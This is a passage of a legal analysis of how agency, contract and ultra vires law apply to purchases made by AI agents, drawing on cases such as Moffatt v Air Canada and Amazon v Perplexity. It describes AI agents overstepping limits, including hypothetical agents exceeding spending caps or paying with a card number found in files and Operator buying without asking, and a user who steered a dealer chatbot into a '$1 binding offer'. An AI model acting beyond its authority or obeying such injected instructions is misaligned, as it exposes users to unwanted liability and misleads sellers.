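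The chair order looks similar if the firm had opened a trade account with the seller, saved a card there and connected its AI agent to the account. The seller received an order for, say, 80 chairs at $500 each, with the firm's name, its usual delivery address and a working card. The seller had no sign of the $10,000 limit, and offices do buy 80 chairs. The seller is probably entitled to the full $40,000, because the firm's private limit does not affect what the seller could reasonably believe. The firm is then left with the $12,000 loss from reselling the chairs, but it chose the agent and was the only party that could have checked it against the limit.

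The outcome changes if the seller could see the limit. Suppose the firm's account terms with the seller provide that any order above $10,000 needs a signature from the finance manager, and the seller's system accepts the $40,000 order without one. The seller could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority, so the order does not bind the firm. The seller takes the chairs back and bears the $6,000 cost. This is true even if nobody in the seller's sales department had read the account terms, because in agency law a person has notice of facts they know or have reason to know.

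The result is less certain when the limit reaches the seller only as data. Some newer payment standards attach a signed record of the user's limits to an order, and the seller's computer may receive that record without any employee seeing it. A seller whose checkout is built to accept such records would find it hard to deny notice of their contents. A spending cap that only the user's bank or card network can see may stop the payment, but it does not affect what the seller could reasonably think about the contract.

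A seller cannot ignore warning signs either. In East Asia Company v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo (2019), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, held that a party cannot rely on apparent authority if it failed to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made. If the firm had never spent more than $2,000 with the seller, and the agent asked for delivery of 80 chairs to a new address in another state, a reasonable seller would probably have telephoned first. Many online sellers have no employee who would notice that such an order was unusual. It would be odd if a seller could improve its legal position by removing the people who might have become suspicious, so a court should probably ask what a person looking at the order would have thought.

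### Accounts, cards and what the agent says about itself

A logged-in account is probably the best evidence a seller can have. Customers are supposed to control their passwords, and a customer who logs an AI agent in lets it look exactly like the customer. Geoffrey Fowler had logged Operator in to his grocery accounts before it bought the eggs. OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before buying, so it had no actual authority for the purchase. The shop, however, saw an ordinary order from Fowler's account with his saved card, so the order probably bound him as soon as the shop accepted it. Many websites also have terms that make customers responsible for all activity in their accounts, which give the seller a contractual argument that does not depend on agency law, though consumer protection rules may limit it.

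Applying apparent authority to Fowler's eggs raises a technical difficulty. The doctrine protects someone who believes that an agent has authority, and the shop presumably had no belief about an agent, because it thought Fowler was clicking the buttons. The Restatement's neighboring rule of estoppel may fit better. Under that rule, a person who carelessly causes a seller to believe that a transaction is on that person's account can be liable if the seller changes its position because of that belief, for instance by packing and delivering eggs. A court is unlikely to excuse a user because the seller mistook his AI agent for him.

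Stored card details are weaker evidence by themselves. They show that the buyer can pay, but a seller who has never dealt with the cardholder knows that the card may be stolen. Past orders help more, because if the firm has paid for six orders the same agent placed, the seller has reason to think that the firm will honor the next one. But six orders of about $8,000 would support another at $9,000 much better than one at $40,000.

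Not all AI agents identify themselves to sellers. Riedl and Desai describe a "disclosure problem" in which computer scientists have mostly thought about the program and its user, whereas under agency law third parties should also know that a principal exists, so that they can decide whether to deal with that person. Amazon has complained that Meta's Muse does not identify itself while browsing. An agent that identifies itself gives the seller a reason to ask about its limits, and a seller that takes a large order without asking may have trouble showing that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. A user who sets strict limits is therefore better off with an agent that identifies itself. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted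 that authority.

An agent's own assurance that it has authority generally does not help bind the principal, because the other party's belief in that authority must be traceable to the principal. The leading English case is Armagas v Mundogas, which the House of Lords decided in 1986. A senior employee of a shipping company agreed to charter a ship for three years. The other side knew he needed special approval for such a deal, and he falsely told them he had obtained it. The company was not liable, because it had done nothing to suggest that he had. If the firm's AI agent types "approved by finance" into the notes on the chair order, a seller that knows about the $10,000 limit should not rely on that note.

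An agent who cannot approve a transaction may, exceptionally, have apparent authority to report that it has been approved. In First Energy v Hungarian International Bank (1993), a customer knew that the bank's senior manager in Manchester could not approve its loan himself. The Court of Appeal still held the bank to his letter offering the loan, because a man in his position had apparent authority to pass on head office's decisions. A firm that sends all its messages to a supplier through an AI agent may have put the agent in a similar position. If the supplier has always learned of the finance manager's approvals from the agent, the firm may not be able to disown a false report of approval.

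A seller may not know that the user exists, for example when an AI agent orders goods for the user through an account in the developer's name. Lawyers call such a user an undisclosed principal. In Watteau v Fenwick (1893), a firm of brewers owned a beerhouse but kept the former owner on as manager and left his name over the door. They forbade him to buy cigars on credit, but he did so anyway. When the seller discovered who owned the business, the court made the brewers pay. English lawyers have criticized the decision for more than a century, because the brewers had made no representation to the seller, who had never heard of them. The Restatement nonetheless has a similar rule: an undisclosed principal cannot rely on secret instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what a seller would normally expect. In the United States, then, a user probably cannot escape liability for purchases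 that exceed a hidden limit by having the agent shop under somebody else's name.

### When the AI agent speaks for the seller

The same questions arise when a business uses the software to deal with its customers. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount within a week, and spent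 months asking for a partial refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

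Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, a tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract). He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, that it had not done so, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on what the chatbot said. He did not decide that the chatbot had authority, or that Air Canada had contracted to give the discount. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The award was about the same as if the chatbot's statement had bound the airline as a promise.

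The decision is a weak precedent because small-claims decisions of this kind do not bind other courts and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it did not produce. Still, the basic reasoning is hard to fault. An employee who gave the same wrong answer by telephone would have exposed the airline to the same claim, and there is no obvious reason why using software instead should reduce its liability.

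A chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, produced a more extreme promise in December 2023. A visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each answer by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and said his budget was $1. The chatbot agreed. The dealer did not sell him the car at that price, and no court ruled on the matter.

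Bakke would almost certainly have lost. Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief that the agent was authorized, and nobody could reasonably believe that a dealer had authorized its website to sell a Tahoe for $1, least of all Bakke, who had just told the chatbot what to say. Ordinary contract law leads to the same result. In Leonard v. Pepsico (1999), a man tried to buy a Harrier fighter jet with Pepsi points after a television commercial jokingly offered one. A federal court in New York dismissed his claim because no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously.

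Moffatt had asked an honest question and received a believable answer. Many disputes will fall between the two cases. The trader who bought the $20,000 van for $14,000 got a 30% discount, which could have been a mistake or a sign that the seller was in a hurry. If the firm had put its AI agent in charge of selling its vehicles, the trader would have a good argument that the agent had apparent authority to agree to that price.

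### Whether software can have authority at all

The discussion so far has assumed that a court would assess an AI agent's authority as it would a person's. The Restatement's commentary instead treats a program as its user's tool. On that view, a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it.

American courts reached similar results long before AI agents. In State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a lapsed car policy from a date before the driver's accident. A federal appeals court held the insurer to the reinstatement, reasoning that a computer operates only as its programmers direct. That was accurate for the computers of 1972 but is less so for language models, because developers do not write out a model's responses in advance and users often cannot predict them.

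Several scholars reach the same conclusion without assuming that programmers control everything. Anthony Bellia, in *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001), doubted that agency law could explain automated contracts, since a legal agent has to consent to the role, and looked instead to contract law's ideas of consent and reliance. Shawn Bayern has argued that contract law needs little adjustment. Courts judge agreement by outward appearances, and people who sign a form without reading it are already bound by terms they do not know. Someone who launches a program that makes offers is in much the same position.

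The best argument against the tool view is that it can leave the user with every risk, including those the user could neither foresee nor control. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), would let courts treat a program as a legal agent without treating it as a legal person. They point out that Roman slaves could make contracts for their owners although Roman law did not recognize them as persons. The user would then answer for what the program did within its actual or apparent authority, but not for everything it did. In a related proposal, Lauren Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) argues that a company that deploys an algorithm whose decisions it cannot predict has agreed to each resulting deal only in a very general way. She would therefore have courts treat the algorithm as a "constructive agent," which the law deems an agent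 for this purpose.

More recent writers tend to borrow from agency law without applying it directly. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses the economics of principals and agents to describe problems such as a user who cannot see what the agent knows. Desai and Riedl use agency law only as a guide for engineers. They add that calling software an agent in the legal sense arguably helps people who want to claim that it has become conscious or reached human-level general intelligence. They would rather enforce limits through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. An API that rejects orders above $10,000 would have prevented the chair dispute under either theory.

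The theories give the same answer more often than this debate suggests. The following table applies them to three versions of the chair order.

| Facts | If agency law applies | If the AI agent is only a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders $40,000 worth through the firm's account, and the seller cannot see the limit | The order binds the firm, by apparent authority | The order binds the firm, because it is the firm's own act |
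| The same order, but the seller knows about the limit | The order does not bind the firm | The firm needs another way out, probably mistake |
| The firm asks the agent only to compare prices. The agent opens an account with a new seller in the firm's name, pays with a card number it found in the firm's files, and buys $40,000 worth | The order probably does not bind the firm, which did nothing the seller could rely on | The order probably binds the firm unless it can prove a mistake |

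In the third version, the outcome can depend on whether the law treats the AI as an agent or as a tool. Under agency law, the seller has to point to something the firm itself said or did, and the agent's use of the firm's name and card is not enough. If the AI is only a tool, the firm's own software placed the order, and saying that it exceeded its authority is no more of a defense than saying that a calculator gave the wrong total. The firm could reply that it never set the software to work making contracts, but that is an argument about the scope of the tool's job, which is very close to an argument about authority.

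The law leaves some room for a compromise. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority covers an "agent or other actor" and does not require the actor to have agreed to anything. A court could therefore apply the test of the seller's reasonable belief to software without deciding that software can consent. This seems the most sensible course because it protects sellers in ordinary cases, gives some weight to limits that sellers can see, and does not require a theory of what a language model is. Its weakness is that the drafters almost certainly meant people and companies when they wrote "actor," given what they said elsewhere about computer programs.

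A court might also apply agency law to the developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Mobley v. Workday, in which a federal trial court in California in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. A court could treat the company as an agent without deciding whether its software was one. In the chair example, the court would then ask what authority the firm had given the developer, and the $10,000 limit would matter again, at least against a seller who knew about it.

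### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important judicial statement on AI shopping agents so far came in a case about computer access. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's behalf. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Comet shopped there anyway and did not send the identifying signal that would have let Amazon block it.

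Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 a federal trial judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, regardless of what Amazon's customers had permitted. The injunction never took effect because the appeals court paused it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, the day the order was due to start.

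In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges set the injunction aside on 4 August. Their decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally does so without authorization, and the judges read that word as meaning a person or a company. However advanced the Assistant is, they wrote, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." They thought Perplexity had not used that tool to enter Amazon's system, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry. In their view, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

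Amazon had argued that the Assistant acted autonomously, that Perplexity's servers directed it, and that its actions were therefore Perplexity's. It relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges replied that the court in Power Ventures had assumed access without discussing it. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes against liability. They noted that Amazon's reading could have made ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

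Applied to contracts, this reasoning would favor the tool view. The person who enters the store with the Assistant's help would also be the buyer, and the firm could not say that its AI agent had exceeded its authority over the chairs. But the judges wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts such as tort, and that the holding covered only "access" on the record before them. No customer in the case was trying to get out of a purchase. The grounds of the decision also transfer poorly to contract law, because a seller seeking payment for chairs is not asking a court to treat anyone as a hacker, and contract law has no rule of lenity and no equivalent of the word "whoever".

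The judges left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to gain entry itself. The consequence, according to a comment by law professor Eric Goldman in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), is that at some undefined point a provider that does enough to help its users becomes the legally relevant actor. The same problem would arise with contracts. A developer whose servers choose each click is harder to describe as the maker of a simple tool than one whose program runs entirely on the user's computer.

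On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court refused to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit had already noted in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service with its own customers. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that this complaint and Amazon's block on Muse both rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

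Such terms could expose a customer to account closure or, in principle, a claim for breach of contract. They would not normally free the customer from a purchase the agent has already made, since a site's ban does not change what the customer authorized. A ban might help a seller cancel an order placed by a forbidden agent, if the seller's terms reserve that right. A seller that ships the goods knowing that an AI agent placed the order would have difficulty relying on the ban later.

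## Ultra vires: acts beyond the powers of a company or public body

An ultra vires act (Latin for "beyond the powers") is one that the company or public body itself has no legal power to do. Under the classic doctrine, an ultra vires contract is void and nobody can ratify it, since an organization cannot approve afterwards what it had no power to do. The firm with $40,000 worth of unwanted chairs could still approve the purchase, because the $10,000 limit applied only to its AI agent and the firm could have ordered the chairs itself.

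Companies have largely left this doctrine behind. Many public bodies have not, and some of them are starting to use AI in their purchasing.

### Why companies can no longer rely on it

The leading case is Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche (1875). A Victorian company had to register an objects clause stating the business it existed to carry on, and Ashbury's covered making, selling and hiring out railway carriages. The company agreed to finance Riche and his brother in building a railway in Belgium, but later abandoned the deal. Riche sued, arguing among other things that the shareholders had approved the contract. The House of Lords held that the contract was void because financing a railway was outside the company's objects, and that even the consent of every shareholder could not have made it valid.

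The doctrine protected investors and lenders from having their money used for a business they had not agreed to fund, as when a carriage company put money into a Belgian railway. But it could leave outsiders unpaid, because objects clauses were public documents and courts treated everyone who dealt with a company as having read them. In Re Jon Beauforte (1953), a company registered to make dresses had switched to making veneered panels. It ordered coke, a fuel, on notepaper that described the new business. When the company failed, the fuel merchant could not claim payment, because he had seen the notepaper and the court presumed he knew the objects clause. By then many companies had protected themselves and their trading partners by registering clauses that listed every business they could think of. The doctrine therefore did little for investors, though it still occasionally left a supplier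 unpaid.

Parliament cut back the ultra vires doctrine for companies in stages from 1972. Under section 39 of the Companies Act 2006, nobody can challenge a company's act on the ground that its constitution left it without capacity. Section 40 protects anyone who deals with the company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorize others to do so, as free of any limit in the constitution. An outsider does not have to ask about such limits, and the law presumes good faith. Knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers is not by itself bad faith.

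Section 40 would help only some sellers who deal with a company's AI agent. Suppose the shareholders of an English company resolve that the directors may not authorize any purchase above £10,000, but the directors give the AI agent a limit of £50,000. A seller who receives a £40,000 order in good faith can ignore the resolution. If the directors instead set the agent's limit at £10,000, the constitution does not contain the limit, so section 40 does not remove it. The seller then has to rely on apparent authority.

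A few uses of the doctrine survive in the Act. A shareholder can ask a court to stop an act that is beyond the directors' powers, but only before the company is legally committed to it, which leaves little time if software completes the purchase in seconds. Directors who exceed their powers remain liable to the company. If the other party is a director or someone connected with one, the company can cancel a transaction that depends on section 40, unless, for example, it has since affirmed the deal. The doctrine also still partly protects charitable companies. An outsider can hold one to an ultra vires contract only if the outsider did not know it was a charity, or paid full value without knowing that the contract was ultra vires.

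Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, reached a similar position. Under section 124 of its corporation law (FindLaw, *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*), lack of power does not invalidate a corporation's act. Stockholders can still seek an injunction, the corporation can sue the officers or directors responsible, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop unauthorized business or dissolve the corporation. A court that sets aside a contract at a stockholder's request can compensate the other party for its losses, but not for expected profits.

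These disputes should be rare, because the Delaware Code allows a corporation to state its purpose as "any lawful act or activity." Section 124 can still surprise lawyers. A commentary on Widener Law's blog describes a case in which a merger violated a company's charter. The court let a claim against the directors continue but refused to undo the merger, because the stockholder had not asked for an injunction.

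### Hammersmith's interest rate swaps

English councils, by contrast, have only the powers that Parliament gives them, expressly or by implication. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (1991), the House of Lords considered whether those powers included entering into interest rate swaps.

In a swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither of them lends. Suppose a bank agrees to pay a council 10% a year on £10 million, and the council agrees to pay the bank the market rate on the same amount. If the market rate is 8%, the council gains £200,000 over the year. If it rises to 15%, the council loses £500,000.

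By March 1989 Hammersmith had borrowed £390 million, and nobody disputed that those loans were lawful. It had also entered into 592 swaps on notional sums of about £6 billion, far more than it needed to manage its debts. It bet throughout that interest rates would fall, but they rose from about 8% to 15% in ten months. The council's auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful. Hammersmith, which stood to escape its losses if he won, supported him, leaving the banks to defend the contracts.

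The banks conceded that purely speculative swaps were unlawful. But they argued that a council could use swaps to manage the interest on its existing loans, because the Local Government Act 1972 lets councils do things that help them carry out their functions. The Court of Appeal accepted that some of the swaps might be valid on this basis. Lord Templeman, with whom the other Law Lords agreed, rejected the argument for all the swaps. In his view, managing debt was not itself one of a council's functions, and a swap linked to a loan was still a bet on interest rates. He also noted that Parliament had expressly given building societies (mutual savings and mortgage lenders) the power to make swaps, but had given councils no such power.

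The ruling also covered councils that had behaved differently from Hammersmith. Most of the roughly 137 councils that had used swaps had apparently done so on a modest scale to steady their borrowing costs, and they lost contracts that had been protecting them. The banks lost expected profits, and many still had to honor matching deals they had made with other institutions. By one estimate, the banks wrote off £600 million.

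On the day of the judgment, a government minister told Parliament that an ordinary lender to a council is entitled to repayment and does not have to ask whether the council has power to borrow (Hansard, 1991). So a bank that had lent Hammersmith £10 million could collect, while a bank that had exchanged interest payments with it on £10 million had no contract. The only apparent reason for giving the second bank less protection is that Parliament had considered loans but not swaps.

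### The lawsuits over the swaps

More than 200 lawsuits followed. In most, a bank sued a council to recover money, but in ten a council sued because it had paid out more than it received. A void contract binds neither side, so whichever party had lost money on the swap could rely on the defect.

The most important case was *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). In June 1987 the bank paid Islington £2.5 million at the start of a swap, in return for paying a lower fixed rate afterwards. The arrangement worked partly as a loan, and Lord Goff thought it attracted councils because it gave them money outside government spending controls. Over the next two years Islington paid the bank £1,354,474.07 in four installments. After the swaps turned out to be void, the trial judge ordered Islington to repay the difference, £1,145,525.93.

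By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the parties were arguing only about interest. The bank wanted compound interest, meaning interest on the interest already due. English judges could award this against someone who held money on trust, so the bank argued that Islington had held the £2.5 million on trust for it from the start. A trust would also have put the bank ahead of other creditors if Islington had been insolvent. Lord Goff saw no reason to give the bank that priority, because it had made a commercial deal and accepted the risk that the council might not pay. The House of Lords found no trust and awarded only simple interest, though Lord Goff, in the minority, would have allowed compound interest even without a trust.

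In Kleinwort Benson v Birmingham City Council (1996), the council argued that the bank had lost nothing because it had hedged its risk with other transactions. The Court of Appeal held that the council still had to repay the money. In Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council (1998), the House of Lords abolished the rule that people could not recover money they had paid because of a mistake about the law. Banks could then reopen swaps that both sides had fully performed years earlier.

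Unwinding a swap took several years and a series of appeals, although Lord Goff remarked that it ought to be simple because it involves only money and each side can pay back what it received. An ultra vires purchase of office chairs would be harder to undo in one respect, because staff may have used the chairs.

*Thirty years of ultra vires* (2018) describes a second wave of these disputes in the English courts after the 1990s, involving public bodies from Norway, the Netherlands and Italy, among others. In one case, the Court of Appeal held in 2010 that two Norwegian municipalities had lacked the power to enter into swaps with an Irish bank, though the bank could recover its money. A bank dealing with a foreign public body therefore needs to know how that body's own law limits its powers. The article identifies a contradiction between the English courts' sympathy for financial markets and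 the harshness of a doctrine that can invalidate a contract years after the parties signed it.

### Contracts that a council can certify

Parliament did not validate the swaps, though the banks asked it to. It acted after a case about a loan guarantee. Allerdale, a council in north-west England, had set up a company to build a leisure pool and guaranteed its bank loan. The company failed, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal held that the guarantee was void. Private investors in schools and other public projects then had reason to worry that their own contracts might be worthless.

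The Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997 lets a council certify that it has power to make a contract. A responsible officer signs the certificate, which must state the contract's purpose and the statutory power behind it. The law then treats the council as having had the power, even if the certificate is wrong. A court can still find the contract unlawful in a judicial review (a public law challenge to the council's decision) or in proceedings brought by an auditor. If it does, the private company receives the compensation the contract provides for that event or, if there is no such term, damages as if the council had broken a valid contract.

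This transfers the risk of a mistake about the council's powers to the council, which is better placed to know them. But the Act mainly covers contracts to provide services or assets for at least five years, along with related financing. If a council's AI agent bought chairs or booked a training course, the contract could not be certified. Even if it could, an officer who had to sign a certificate for each purchase would be doing much of the agent's work.

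Councils' powers have also grown. Waller and Dorling, in *Interest rate swaps*, ask how Plymouth City Council could enter into a swap after Hazell. The most likely answer is the Localism Act 2011, which lets English councils do most things that an individual may do, subject to limits in other statutes. Fewer contracts are therefore void under the doctrine, though a lawyer advising a bank would still want to check the council's powers.

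### Dealing with the US government

American law reaches a similar result for federal agencies by refusing to apply apparent authority to them. The classic case is *Federal Crop Ins. Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Farmers in Idaho applied to the government-owned corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agent that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which they had already planted with winter wheat. The agent advised them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it, and the corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. Neither the farmers nor, apparently, the agent knew about the exclusion.

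The Supreme Court accepted that a private insurer would probably have had to pay. But it held, five to four, that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent lacks authority, even if the agent is unaware of the limit. The corporation had published the exclusion in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which counted as notice to everyone. Justice Felix Frankfurter quoted an older saying that people "must turn square corners when they deal with the Government." Justice Robert Jackson replied in dissent that there was "no reason why the square corners should constitute a one-way street." He added that a farmer who tried to keep up with the Federal Register would never have time to plant any crops.

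In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Court gave the rule a constitutional basis for some claims. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, drove a school bus and drew a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. He asked a Navy personnel office how much overtime he could work. It described a rule that Congress had repealed and gave him an outdated form with the same rule on it. He earned $19,936 in 1986, over the limit, and lost $3,993 in benefits.

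Richmond argued that the government should have to stand by its advice. The Court replied that the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where Congress has authorized them, so an official's mistake could not entitle Richmond to money that a statute denied him. It left open whether such a mistake could ever bind the government in other kinds of cases. Some lower courts had ruled that it could, but the Court observed that it had reversed every such ruling it had reviewed.

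The reasoning is strongest where an official would otherwise spend money that Congress had refused to provide. It is weaker in Merrill, where the corporation had written the exclusion itself and could have trained its agents to know it. Merrill is also not strictly an ultra vires case, because the corporation had the power to insure wheat crops on terms it chose. The defect was closer to an agent's lack of authority, which someone with enough authority can cure.

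### A public agency's purchasing agent

Federal agencies already use AI to support purchasing, mostly to check and compare documents. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) counts more than 50 disclosed uses of generative AI, AI agents or language processing in civilian agencies' procurement or administrative work. Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement* (2026) describes a trial in which three AI agents reviewed a mock $8.5 million proposal for compliance problems. The article comes from the group that ran the trial, and a fictitious bid is an easy test. Bouffard, Roe and colleagues (2026) discuss AI that generates, evaluates and awards contract proposals. An agent that places orders by itself would be a small further step.

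Suppose a federal agency authorizes an AI agent to order up to $10,000 of furniture, and the agent orders $40,000 worth of chairs. A private firm would probably have to pay, because the seller saw an ordinary order from an established account. That argument fails against the government. *1.602-1 Authority*, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), allows contracting officers, the officials who make federal contracts, to bind the government only within the authority delegated to them. They receive their limits in writing, and information about those limits must be readily available to the public.

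A seller can therefore check a contracting officer's limit, but it may not know which officer, if any, is responsible for an order placed by software. If a clerk with no contracting authority had set up the AI agent, the order would not bind the government. If an officer with authority to spend $250,000 had set it up, the seller could argue that the software was only a tool and that the officer had placed the $40,000 order, well within the limit. The agency would answer that the officer never decided to buy these chairs. It could add that the FAR forbids any contract unless the contracting officer has ensured that it meets all legal requirements, and that an officer who knew nothing of the order could hardly have done so. The agency's answer seems better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

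If the order does not bind the government, the seller can ask the agency to ratify it. The FAR's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments* covers agreements that are not binding solely because the government's representative lacked authority. An official with authority can approve them, normally if the agency has received a benefit, the price is fair and money was available when the order went out. Ratification protects a seller only if the agency is willing to grant it. Employees also have a reason to be careful that software lacks, because agencies can discipline them for making unauthorized commitments.

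The wording of these rules is changing because the government is rewriting the FAR. Guidance from the Department of Energy (2025) lists the sections on authority and ratification under new numbers, and the Department of Homeland Security has told its contracting officers to follow the rewritten text. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that the formal proposal to replace this part of the FAR came out in June. The rewrite keeps both sections, which suggests that the basic approach will survive.

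An English council has power to buy furniture, so its AI agent's order for too many chairs is not ultra vires, and the seller could rely on apparent authority as it would against a firm. Under the Local Government Act 1972, a breach of a council's own standing orders on contracts does not invalidate a contract, and the other party need not ask about them. However, the Act lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, and does not mention software. A council that left the decision to buy entirely to an AI agent might have delegated something it had no power to delegate. It could avoid this argument by having an officer decide what to buy and using the agent only to place the order.

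| The AI agent's order | Does it bind the buyer? | Can the buyer approve it later? |
|---|---|---|
| A private firm's agent exceeds a limit that the seller cannot see | Yes, by apparent authority | No need |
| An English council's agent buys too many chairs | Probably, by apparent authority | Yes, if approval is needed |
| An English council's agent makes a contract that the council has no power to make | No | No |
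| A US federal agency's agent exceeds its limit | Probably not | Yes, through an official with authority |

### Is an AI agent's limit like an objects clause?

An AI agent's spending limit can be compared to the objects clause of a Victorian company. Outsiders can learn from either one, in advance, what the other side is prepared to do. A seller that ignores a published limit has little cause for complaint. Checking is also much easier than it was in 1875, when a supplier had to inspect a company's registered documents. A checkout program can now compare an order with a $10,000 limit almost effortlessly.

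Once courts treated outsiders as knowing the limits in objects clauses, companies wrote clauses so broad that they limited nothing. Users of AI agents might likewise set very broad limits if sellers began to refuse orders from agents with narrow ones. Jackson's objection in Merrill applies to any limit that is public but hard to find, such as one on page 40 of a developer's documentation. A limit sent with the order gives the seller fair notice.

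Ashbury's objects clause limited what the company itself could do, and its shareholders could not waive it afterwards, which made ultra vires so severe. An AI agent's limit restricts only the agent, so the comparison fails. The firm could have bought $40,000 worth of chairs through an employee on the same day, and it can ratify the agent's order the next morning or raise the limit whenever it likes. The limit does not affect the firm's legal capacity, so there is no reason to treat the order as void.

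Treating the transaction as void would also hurt later buyers, such as the florist with the van, and would let the seller walk away if prices rose, as councils that had lost money on their swaps could. An objects clause protected shareholders and lenders who had no part in the contract, but a spending limit mainly protects the user who set it. Agency law already protects that user when the seller knows about the limit.

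The two kinds of limit can coincide when a public body programs its legal restrictions into its software. Suppose a council has no statutory power to make a certain type of investment, and instructs its AI agent never to make one. If the agent makes one anyway, the contract is void because the council lacked the power to enter into it. The contract would also be void if the council had not given the instruction, or if the finance director had signed it in person.

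## Mistake and deception: cancelling a deal the agent was allowed to make

A user who wants to escape an AI agent's purchase can argue that the agent had no authority to buy. Alternatively, the user can argue that the purchase was a mistake, even though the agent had authority or the law treats it as if it did.

The firm can make both complaints about the $40,000 order for office chairs. Suppose it asked for 20 chairs at $500 each and the agent ordered 80. The firm can argue that the order broke the $10,000 limit and so does not bind it. If the seller could not see the limit, apparent authority will probably defeat that argument. The firm can then argue that it meant to buy 20 chairs and got the other 60 by mistake. If the limit had been $50,000, mistake would have been its only argument.

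Mistake is harder for the firm to rely on than lack of authority, because the firm has to prove the mistake, whereas the seller has to prove that the agent had authority. In a mistake case there is usually already a contract, because courts go by outward appearances and an order for 80 chairs looks like an agreement to buy 80. Even if the firm proves the mistake, the contract is normally only voidable, so the firm must still cancel in time and return the chairs.

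### What the seller has to know

Courts rarely excuse a unilateral mistake, meaning one that only one side made. Stern and Greenwood set out the American test, from section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harm the person who made it, and that person must not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or the effect of the mistake must make enforcing the contract unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

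In their example, a customer has to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, and her AI agent books a trip to Paris, France. The French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect an error, but it might if the agent had added a note that the guest was coming for a conference in Paris, Texas. The chair seller received no such hint.

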